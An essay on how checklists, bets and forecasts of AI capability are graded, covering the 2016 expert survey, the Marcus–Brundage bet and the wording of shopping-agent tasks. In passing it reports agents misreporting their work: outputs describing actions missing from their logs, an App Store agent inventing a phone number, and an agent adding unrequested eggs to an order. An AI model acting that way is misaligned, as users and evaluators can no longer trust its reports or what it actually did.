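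Those agents are more than a year old, so 2.5% is not a fair grade for current ones. The method is still useful because the evaluators looked at the whole delivery. An agent that writes a good script but delivers a video file that won't open has failed the client, even though it completed most of the steps. The test was also more orderly than real freelancing because it left out work that depends on talking to the client, who may change the brief halfway through.

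### How fast the gap can close

A reader of Brooks's August post asked whether the delays were getting shorter, so that a change that once took 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that people in every earlier boom had also believed their time was different. History supports him, but his own scorecard contains a counterexample. By his account, ChatGPT was in the public mind in December 2022 and became the big new thing in AI during 2023. The research behind it went back decades, but its rise from a curiosity took about a year. He also grants that coding assistants made real progress in little more than a year.

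Both of these are software. A company can give a new model to millions of people who already own a computer, and users can correct the mistakes it makes in a draft. A taxi company needs a car for every few passengers, and passengers can't undo a collision.

Even so, Waymo grew quickly once its service worked. eWeek reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Waymo's figure for February 2026 was just over 400,000 weekly rides, which was still fast growth but less than half of what eWeek had projected.

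Eleven years passed between Brooks's first ride in 2012 and those 10,000 weekly rides, and a checklist that asked every year whether cars could drive themselves might have recorded "partly" throughout. That grade would not have shown that rapid growth was coming. Despite his doubts about videos, Brooks isn't a pessimist about robots. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the slides for a talk subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are not Sufficient", Brooks (2025) calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, because smartphones and electric scooters have made cameras, batteries and motors so cheap.

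Another way to close the gap is to change the world to suit the machine. Factories have done this for decades by putting parts where the robot is programmed to reach for them. In 2018 Brooks thought cities might do something similar by banning human drivers from large areas, so that driverless cars could coordinate with each other. He predicted that a major city would do it between 2027 and 2031. By July 2026 he knew of no city that had considered it, except perhaps Singapore, and Waymo's cars were still sharing the road with human drivers.

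## Counting finished tasks and grading old lists again

A dated list gets more useful as it ages, because anyone can count the tasks that AI has since done and compare the total with the forecasts. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, did this for the 32 tasks in the AI Impacts survey, about six and a half years after researchers answered it. He judged that AI had done 10 of them. Some grades were debatable, and his 90% interval for the total was 7 to 15.

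He added up the experts' probabilities to find how many tasks they had expected to be finished. If twenty tasks each have a 15% chance, we should expect about three of them to be finished, even though each one probably won't be. The sum over all 32 tasks was about 9, so the experts' total was almost exactly right.

### Right about how many, wrong about which

Levermore also checked the forecasts task by task with a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. In his version, lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the task happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

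He gave the experts a score of 0.19 in the first version of his post and 0.21 in the edited version, after readers persuaded him to change two grades. Beating the best StarCraft players went from done to not done, and explaining a game-playing program's moves went from not done to done, so the number of tasks graded done stayed at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50% and the squared error is 0.25 either way. The forecast for explaining moves was 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which accounts for the whole difference between the two scores.

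Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

The forecasts look less accurate task by task. The experts had given eight tasks at least an even chance by then, and AI had done only four of them: grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions and playing poker. It hadn't done StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, or laundry. But it had done six of the 24 tasks that the experts considered less likely, including writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore noticed the same pattern, with AI ahead of the forecasts on text and code and behind them on games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

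He still gave the experts some credit for knowing which areas would move fastest, because randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. But a shuffle is easy to beat, since it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts.

Levermore rounded probabilities down, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. This rounding doesn't explain the result, because the experts still score about 0.22 if we draw straight lines between their answers instead.

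### From "feasible" to "publicly done"

The survey asked when a leading lab *could* get each task working within a year. Levermore couldn't observe that, so he checked whether anyone had publicly done the task by February 2023. Any task done by then had presumably been feasible a year earlier, so he compared his grades with the forecasts for February 2022.

An unfinished task may still have been feasible. The experts gave Angry Birds a 90% chance of being feasible within six years. It counts as a miss, but Levermore thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried. He guessed there was a 40–50% chance that top labs could have managed two of four neglected tasks if they had started a year earlier, which would have brought the total to 12.

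Readers also disputed several grades:

- **StarCraft:** DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players in 2019, but the item requires beating the best ones at least half the time. One reader replied that AlphaStar had played with a limit on its speed, and that without the limit it could probably have beaten anyone.
- **School essay:** The item asks for a history essay that would get high marks. Levermore couldn't find a public example. One reader had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution and sent the essay to a friend who taught history. She gave it 5 out of 9, a good pass but not a high mark. Levermore later thought that GPT-4, which came out that March, met the standard. Counting the essay would have made the total 11 and the Brier score 0.24.
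- **Atari:** In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought this probably made the item feasible. Levermore graded it as not done. The item says "all Atari games", and there are hundreds.
- **Sorting:** The item describes a neural network that learns to sort lists much longer than any it trained on. Levermore accepted a fast sorting algorithm that uses machine learning, while a member of AI Impacts at first thought the wording ruled it out.

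### Ten of the tasks in December 2026

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the items in full, so they can be graded again. In this table, a yes means that somebody has publicly done the task as worded, or that results on similar or harder tasks leave little doubt that AI can do it. The dates are when the median respondent, among those who answered in years, expected an even chance of success.

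| Task | Even chance by | Levermore, 2023 | December 2026 | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | No | Yes | AI improved |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | No | Yes | AI improved |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual person | 2023 | No | Probably yes | AI improved |
| Think of and prove theorems for top journals | 2066 | No | Partly (proofs only) | AI improved, but the wording asks for more |
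| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | No | Not shown | AI improved, but the wording sets a time limit |
| Write Python code for quicksort from examples | 2026 | Yes | Yes, if training data doesn't count as help | Wording |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | Yes | Disputed | Wording |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | No | No, but probably feasible | Wording |
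| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | No | Yes, if "all" means the usual 57 | Wording |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | No | Unclear | Wording |

The evidence for the Putnam is indirect but strong. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a Chinese model got full marks at the 2026 IMO. The best systems had scored 35 out of 42 the year before. The Putnam covers university mathematics, but AI now solves research problems too, so it would be very surprising if the best systems couldn't match the top students.

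The best evidence on theorems comes from First Proof (2026), which tests AI on unpublished research problems. In October, it gave five systems ten problems each, with a 24-hour limit and no human input. ProofCouncil, a system that runs on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. The write-ups were weaker, and reviewers gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score.

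The survey item also requires AI to come up with the theorems, whereas mathematicians had chosen these ten problems and knew that each had a solution of at most 12 pages. The AI must also succeed "routinely". In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

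The translation item only requires AI to match a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Levermore answered no in 2023, partly because three bilingual friends thought they translated better than AI, though a reader found ChatGPT usually better than himself between English and Italian. Models have improved a lot since then, but the item covers "most popular languages", and a few good results in Italian don't show that AI meets the standard in Czech or Arabic. The essay item requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looked for copied text. If the phrase now includes software that looks for AI writing, the item's grade could change even if the essay stayed the same.

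Computer games show how much a time limit matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for a test made of unfamiliar games. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in one set and 98.6% at a cost of $17,332 in the other. Human participants earned about $12.78 per game before bonuses. So AI can learn new games at these costs, but the survey item allows less than ten minutes of play, and the game could be any on sale.

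The song item may never get a firm grade, because whether a song reaches the Top 40 can depend on promotion and people's curiosity about AI as well as on how good it is.

A strict grader could count three of these ten tasks as done: the Putnam, the essay and translation. A lenient grader could also count quicksort, sorting, StarCraft and Atari, for a total of seven. The systems that would justify those four extra passes all existed before Levermore graded the list.

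Even the number of tasks due by 2026 is uncertain. Among researchers who answered in years, the median respondent expected an even chance within a decade for 28 of the 32 tasks. When Grace and colleagues combined those answers with those of researchers who had estimated probabilities for fixed dates, the number fell to 20. For the Top 40 song, the first group's median was an even chance within ten years, while the second group's median probability for that period was 27.5%.

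### The bet on eight out of ten

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage reduces a count of tasks to a win or a loss. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He gave ten-to-one odds, so he would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". In a post about GPT-6 Astra, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said that no AI had succeeded on any of them as far as he knew. Brundage was confident in 2025 that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, according to Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*. At the end of 2025, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps pass the task about understanding novels, but not four of the ten.

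Like Levermore, Marcus counted what AI "has solved", but the bet is about what would be feasible on a modest budget, so the judges may be more generous than he is.

Converting proofs into a computer-checkable form is probably the task closest to a yes. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also wrote the whole argument in the formal language Lean, and that the Lean community verified it. OpenAI's ten solutions in August also came with Lean versions.

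But the bet is about other people's proofs, which often leave out steps the author considers obvious. In a later clarification, Marcus and Brundage proposed a test in which the AI must convert every paper in a set of 20 from different areas of mathematics. They limited the test to papers that rely on results already in a formal library, or within a modest amount of extra reading. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of converting all 20.

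AI is also close to meeting the condition on **new video games**. The evidence includes GPT-6 Astra's results and a June run in which Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The bet allows "minutes or hours" to learn the basics of almost any new game, so the judges would have to decide how many games to try and how many hours are too many.

The tasks involving films, obituaries and legal briefs all require AI not to invent anything, and Marcus says models still make things up. None of these tasks has a set number of films or briefs for the AI to handle. A system that invents a case in one brief out of 200 would almost always pass a test of five briefs and fail a test of a thousand.

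**Bug-free code** is difficult for a similar reason. A system that averages one mistake per 10,000 lines would be very good by human standards, but if its mistakes are independent, only about 37% of its 10,000-line programs would have none. The bet requires the AI to succeed reliably on programs longer than that.

The tasks involving discoveries, books and screenplays will probably decide the bet, because Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three even if it does the other seven.

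The Riemann proof is the nearest candidate for a discovery, but the bet allows only "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing and stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months. Alpöge gives Claude more credit, saying that he set up the combination of ideas in a simpler problem and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Even by his account, a person was heavily involved. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a *scientific* discovery.

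With a year to go, a generous judge might therefore accept novels, games and formal proofs today. That is well short of eight, but recent progress in mathematics is a good reason not to treat the remaining five as impossible. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus also gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions about novels reliably by 2030, and a 90% chance of formalizing proofs. These forecasts differ partly because of the later deadline, but also because someone can be confident about several tasks and still doubt that AI will reach eight.

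### A list with AI models as graders

In August, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published an early review of ten forecasts its author had made in January. In each of five areas, the author had given AI an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. With those probabilities, AI would do five of the ten tasks on average.

The author had Fable and OpenAI's model Sol do much of the grading. AI had clearly done two of the tasks, playing a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO. Both models rated making a simple visual novel, a kind of story game, as something AI could probably do. Writing a paper for a top mathematics journal was "beaten in spirit", because AI had solved open problems but might not explain the solutions well enough to be published.

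The models gave different answers on whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone reporting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. The author leaned towards Sol's answer but graded the task unclear, since an agent might manage the party if somebody spent more on it than a birthday party would justify.

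According to Fable's first answer, AI had also made a coherent four-minute video with two characters. When the author asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for the actual example is an easy way to check a grade, whether the grader is a model or a person.

The count in August was two to five, depending on how the doubtful cases are graded. The author concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected. That is plausible, since more than four months of the year remained, but it relies more on the author's sense of each area than on the count.

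### What a total takes for granted

Adding up yeses gives every item the same weight. On the Planned Obsolescence list, finishing a Pokémon game counts as much as organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights deliberately in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult. They divide those abilities into ten domains and give each one 10 points. GPT-5 got 9 for knowledge, 10 each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving memories, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. Other weights give quite different totals:

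| How the domains count | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| The three memory domains count double | 25% | 50% |
| Storing and retrieving memories form one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Only the weakest domain counts | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row may be the most surprising, because it keeps the domains equally weighted and changes only how many domains memory is divided into. Anyone who writes a list of tasks makes the same choice when they split one task into two. The last row is extreme, but it suits a job that requires remembering on Friday what happened on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

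A count can also include one advance several times. Three of Levermore's ten finished tasks were answering simple factual questions, open-ended questions, and questions with no definite answer. One good chatbot can do all three, so it adds three to the total.

Whether the tasks depend on each other matters even more when there is a threshold. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of doing each of ten tasks. If the tasks are independent, it has a 38% chance of doing at least eight. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, so that AI does either all ten or none, the chance is 70%. The expected number of successes is seven in both cases.

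Finally, people often read a total as if the items were a fair sample. As of September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts, of which only one, an IMO gold medal in 2025, had come true. In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the previous 18 months.

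The Ledger and Todd looked at different people's predictions. The Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and its misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd compared AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and found that, for the most part, only the company leaders had been too optimistic. Both results could be right, but 20% isn't the success rate of AI forecasts in general. Taylor, who also found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

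### When the standard moves

A grader can change the standard without changing the list, for example by deciding, after AI has done a task, that the task never required much intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, where Scott Alexander introduced the image bet, describes this as a cycle. Somebody shows off a new AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they need real intelligence. A later model does those tasks, and the critics find new ones.

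Marcus disputes this. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't fix invented facts and poor reasoning, and that this still seems true. The other person replied with things Marcus had written about GPT-2. They were partly arguing about different things. Marcus offered his examples as symptoms of a general problem, and a model can pass every example while the problem remains. But the examples only test the general claim if passing them could count as evidence against it.

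The Riemann hypothesis is a good case for comparison because people had named it in advance. Marcus likens the proof to Deep Blue's win at chess, an impressive use of brute force that didn't lead to much else. He points to the proof's length (250,000 pages) and its dependence on a large library of formal mathematics that other fields don't have. Mowshowitz quotes the opposite view from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that no other mathematical result had been named so often beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, so calling the problem easy now would be odd. Marcus's objection does predate the proof, since he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

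Headlines can also change the standard used to judge a result. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) described a model that had solved six or seven of ten research problems in an earlier First Proof test. Very few mathematicians could have solved six research problems from such different fields, but a C– suggests a mediocre student.

People also count a task as done when AI has done something easier. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI working autonomously wouldn't be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by 2030. Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced its ten solutions. "It still has not happened", he said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, but he expected it very soon.

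Litt's concession may prove a good forecast, but a checklist that recorded it as a yes would be wrong as of August 2026. Litt also says he had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and he now thinks that is definitely false. Even the Riemann proof, a far bigger result in number theory than most *Annals* papers, wouldn't meet the terms of his bet, because Alpöge spent months guiding it.

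## Writing a task so that its grade can be checked

In 2010, Russell and Norvig's textbook gave a yes to the item about buying a week's groceries on the Web, but the item leaves out most of what a stranger would need to check that grade. In conversation, people might shorten it further to "AI can buy a week's groceries".

A real shopping test shows how much the missing details matter. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) describes giving a picture of a 16-item shopping list to OpenAI's agent of that name, which could operate websites. The agent copied 15 items, missing the onions, and found the nearest Harris Teeter supermarket, but gave up because a safety filter had blocked the shop's login page. After Lee typed "let me log into the Harris Teeter website" and entered a password, the agent ordered the 15 items.

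If 16 items count as a week's groceries, the grade for this test changes as we add details:

| Detail | Wording added | Grade for Lee's test |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Buy a week's groceries" | Yes, since the agent placed an order |
| System and date | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Yes |
| Setting | Harris Teeter's website | Yes |
| Tools | A web browser and the customer's account | Yes |
| Human help | The customer enters a password and does nothing else | No, since Lee had to get the agent going again |
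| Human help, relaxed | The customer may also help with logging in | Yes |
| Success condition | Everything on the list and nothing else | No, since the onions were missing |
| Attempts | Success with at least 19 lists out of 20 | Not tested, since Lee used one list |
| Cost | A limit on computing and on the customer's time | Unknown |
| Harm | No unapproved payments or dangerous products | Unknown, since one order shows very little |
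| Evidence | Lists, baskets and logs that others can check | Depends on trusting Lee's account |

### Filling in the details

A grade without a date would have been wrong within weeks. In June 2025, OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, put only 13 of the 16 items in the basket, even after Lee corrected its mistakes in copying the list. By November 2026, ChatGPT could fill a supermarket pick-up order without a mistake, according to *ChatGPT peut faire les courses à votre place* (Grumiaux, 2026).

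Results can depend on the **setting**, even from one website to another. Retail Week's *ChatGPT shopping agent falters on half of UK’s big four grocers* warned that shoppers might have technical problems at two of the UK's four biggest supermarkets. Copies of shopping websites can also be easier than the originals. In *ShopGym* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on 67% of tasks about returns policies on copied websites, compared with 44% on the originals.

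An agent's **tools** can remove some of the work from a task. OpenAI (2025) announced in December that customers could fill a basket and pay through the Instacart app inside ChatGPT. This direct connection should spare the agent much of the clicking that a website requires, so "buys groceries through Instacart" and "buys groceries with a browser" should be separate items.

It's useful to separate **human help** that any shopper would need from help that makes up for the agent's mistakes. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, where they had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of its login details.

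The **success condition** must cover unwanted items as well as missing ones. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small models in a simulated shop. In general shopping, the best model got everything the customer wanted in 66% of trials, but no model got exactly the right basket in more than 57%. The condition may also need to cover price. In an experiment at McGill University, agents chose the lowest unit price less often when their instructions were vague and checking product details was costly (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*).

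Published reports don't always make the number of **attempts** clear. Visa had 22 agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. According to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), each agent made 15 trips, and the best two succeeded 82% of the time. No number of successes out of 15 rounds to 82%, but 37 out of 45 does, so each agent may have made 15 trips for each of the three products.

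The **cost** of a success includes the cost of the failures before it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, including purchases and bookings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%, at an average of $7.51 per task. Qwen 3.5 succeeded on 26.1% at $1.02 per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $23 per success for Claude and $4 for Qwen. The customer's time also matters, and Grumiaux counts preparation and permissions against the flawless basket.

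A person's approval doesn't always prevent harm. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor received 72 eggs because an agent had added four cartons to the basket. Eggs weren't on the list, but the investor checked out without noticing them. The extra eggs were a nuisance, but an unexpected product containing nuts could put someone with an allergy in hospital.

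Finally, the **evidence** has to be sufficient to check the claim. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's shop, a grader could check what the agent had bought using the final basket and the customer's hidden list. To check whether the agent had described the products truthfully, the grader also needed the shop's catalogue. The agent's report isn't enough, because some models' output described actions that didn't appear in their logs.

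With all nine details, the item might read:

> [Model and version] fills baskets on the website of [supermarket] between 1 and 7 March 2027, using only a web browser and the customer's existing account. It works from photographs of 20 new shopping lists with 16 items each. The customer may log in and approve payment but gives no other help. A basket succeeds if it holds the right quantity of everything on the list and nothing else. The agent must succeed with at least 19 lists on the first attempt. Each basket may take up to $2 of computing and five minutes of the customer's time. The agent fails the whole test if it makes even one unapproved payment or chooses even one product containing an allergen that the list rules out. The testers publish the lists, the final baskets and the agent's logs.

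This example is an illustration with invented limits, so it has no results and its grade has to be "not tested". Luck could still affect the grade if an agent were tested. An agent that gets 95% of such lists right would fail the 19-basket requirement about 26% of the time, and one that gets 80% right would meet it about 7% of the time.

### What published reporting proposals require

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) propose similar rules for reporting AI evaluations in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, mainly to stop averages from hiding failures. They describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong about 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

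They make four recommendations:

- Break results down by features that may affect performance, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label them in each test case.
- Publish every recorded result for every case.
- Publish the information about each case that other researchers need for their own analyses.

*ShopGym* shows why breaking results down by type of task is useful. On real shops, GPT-5 found an exact product every time, but it completed only 60% of multi-step tasks and 11% of tasks about shipping policies. A shopper could learn little about any of these from an average. Burnell and colleagues admit that labelling cases takes work, and that patterns in small groups of results may be due to chance.

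McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a stricter standard for reports on whether a model could help somebody misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded the test
- how they got the model to perform at its best
- the model's results
- a comparison with people, or a reason for not having one
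- what the developer concludes from the results

Each criterion sets a minimum and a standard for full credit. A report that misses the minimum doesn't satisfy the criterion, and one that meets only the minimum partly satisfies it. For example, a report meets the minimum for test size by giving the number of questions the model answered. If the testers used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the test's original length and how they chose the questions. Most checklists have no such written definition of a middle grade.

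McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. The grocery item sets its passing score at 19 lists out of 20, but it has no comparison with people. If careful shoppers typically get two of the 20 baskets wrong, requiring 19 correct may be too strict. The standard covers only reporting, so a report could meet every criterion while describing a bad test.

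Developers and evaluators rarely report all this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

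Reuel and colleagues' framework covers an evaluation from design to publication, but they don't require every field, partly because evaluators have rarely adopted long forms. That seems sensible for checklists too. Thirty items as long as the grocery example would run to about 4,000 words, and few people would read them. A date, any human help and the number of attempts would fit on one line.

### Questions that somebody has to settle later

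Forecasters write questions before anyone knows the answer, so each question usually needs a deadline, a measure and a source for the result. Small changes to these terms can change the forecast a lot. Forecasts on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that "more than two" of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, but a 17% chance that Brundage would win his bet with Marcus, which requires eight by the end of 2027.

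Epoch AI's review of a survey with 421 forecasters shows what measurable questions can achieve, and how they can go wrong even so:

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | The starting score came from OpenAI and the final one from Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower |
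| Best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July |
| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for persuasion? | 40% chance | Void | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | The starting figure in the survey was months old |

Unlike a yes or no, the numbers show how far off each forecast was. They also allow a fair test of confidence. Forecasters could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

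The question about persuasion had a clear source, but OpenAI owned that source and could change it. Similar questions about OpenAI's other risk ratings did get answers, because they relied on OpenAI's own judgement. Forecasters therefore had to predict both what the models could do and how the company would rate them, and some expected it to be reluctant to report an increase.

The benchmarks also left out much of the work they were supposed to represent. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches human experts, and AI reached 1.13, a result that covers only five of the seven problems. But Epoch AI points out that the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The result is good evidence about the five problems, but it doesn't show that AI can automate AI research.

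Revenue is measurable without being a benchmark, and it reflects what people pay for. But it doesn't show which tasks AI did for them, so it couldn't replace a checklist.

### Informal lists and benchmarks

An informal list is quick to write and easy to read. Lee tried groceries, a light bulb purchase, a travel plan and a spreadsheet in one day. Zhang and colleagues needed a person to complete each of their 153 tasks first, as a reference for judging the agents. They also left out tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a payment they couldn't safely block, though an informal list can include such tasks right away.

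A loosely worded task is also harder to train for. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can optimise a model for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark.

However, a single test like Lee's can't rank two agents or show whether an improvement was luck. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, and other researchers can often repeat it. That also makes it useful for tracking small improvements, which a checklist would miss until somebody changed a grade.

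Problems arise when people treat a benchmark score as a measure of general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

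Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is finite and reflects the people who made it. The makers of GLUE, a benchmark for "general language understanding", started with about 30 suggestions from colleagues and narrowed them down partly by licensing and file format. In ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues think adding more tasks wouldn't remove these limits. They would keep benchmarks for specific, practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what changes.

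A benchmark can be a useful sign of general ability without covering all of it. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall together with their scores on coding and research benchmarks, perhaps because all of them depend on a shared underlying ability. This makes it reasonable to use benchmarks to compare models, but the link could weaken if developers trained a model heavily for one of the tests. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job.

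Raji and colleagues' criticism also applies to checklists. A list called "What AI can do" covers far less than its title suggests, although its separate grades at least let readers see what each one covers.

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a run as failed if a website's defences against bots stop the agent. That is fair if the question is whether a customer will get the order, but such a failure may have little to do with whether the agent can shop.

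Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest adding *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts a few long, messy tasks and people study what it did. They ask testers to state what ability the test measures, record human help, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent during the run, practise beforehand and report the cost. The app test cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Almost all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had approved it, so the total alone would make building and submitting the app look about forty times more expensive than it was.

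These evaluations resemble a checklist item with good notes. They can give early warning that something is possible, but Kapoor and colleagues accept that they are hard to repeat and that one success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

### What precision costs

A developer could pass the long grocery item with a program written for a single supermarket, using a table that matches common product names to pages on its website. The program might fill all 20 baskets correctly but fail at another supermarket, or at the same one after a website redesign. It would get a yes without the general shopping ability that most readers had in mind.

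The same thing can happen without anyone trying to exploit the wording. FrontierMath accepts only answers a program can check, but a model can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly. "Publishes an app on the App Store" is also easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues' agent did it. But the app had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number. The image bet also had precise terms, but people still disagreed about what passing it meant.

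Extra conditions can block some of these shortcuts. For example, the testers could choose the supermarket after the developer has finished the system, and keep the lists secret until the test. But every condition makes the test more expensive and the item harder to read, and if the item is strict enough, an agent that would satisfy most customers may fail it.

A loose phrase such as "buys a week's groceries" is usually better kept as a heading, with two or three precise items under it that differ in important ways. One item could use printed lists at a familiar supermarket, and another could use handwritten lists at a supermarket the developer didn't know about in advance. An agent that passes only the first should get a yes for "fills baskets from printed lists at this supermarket", but not for "buys a week's groceries".
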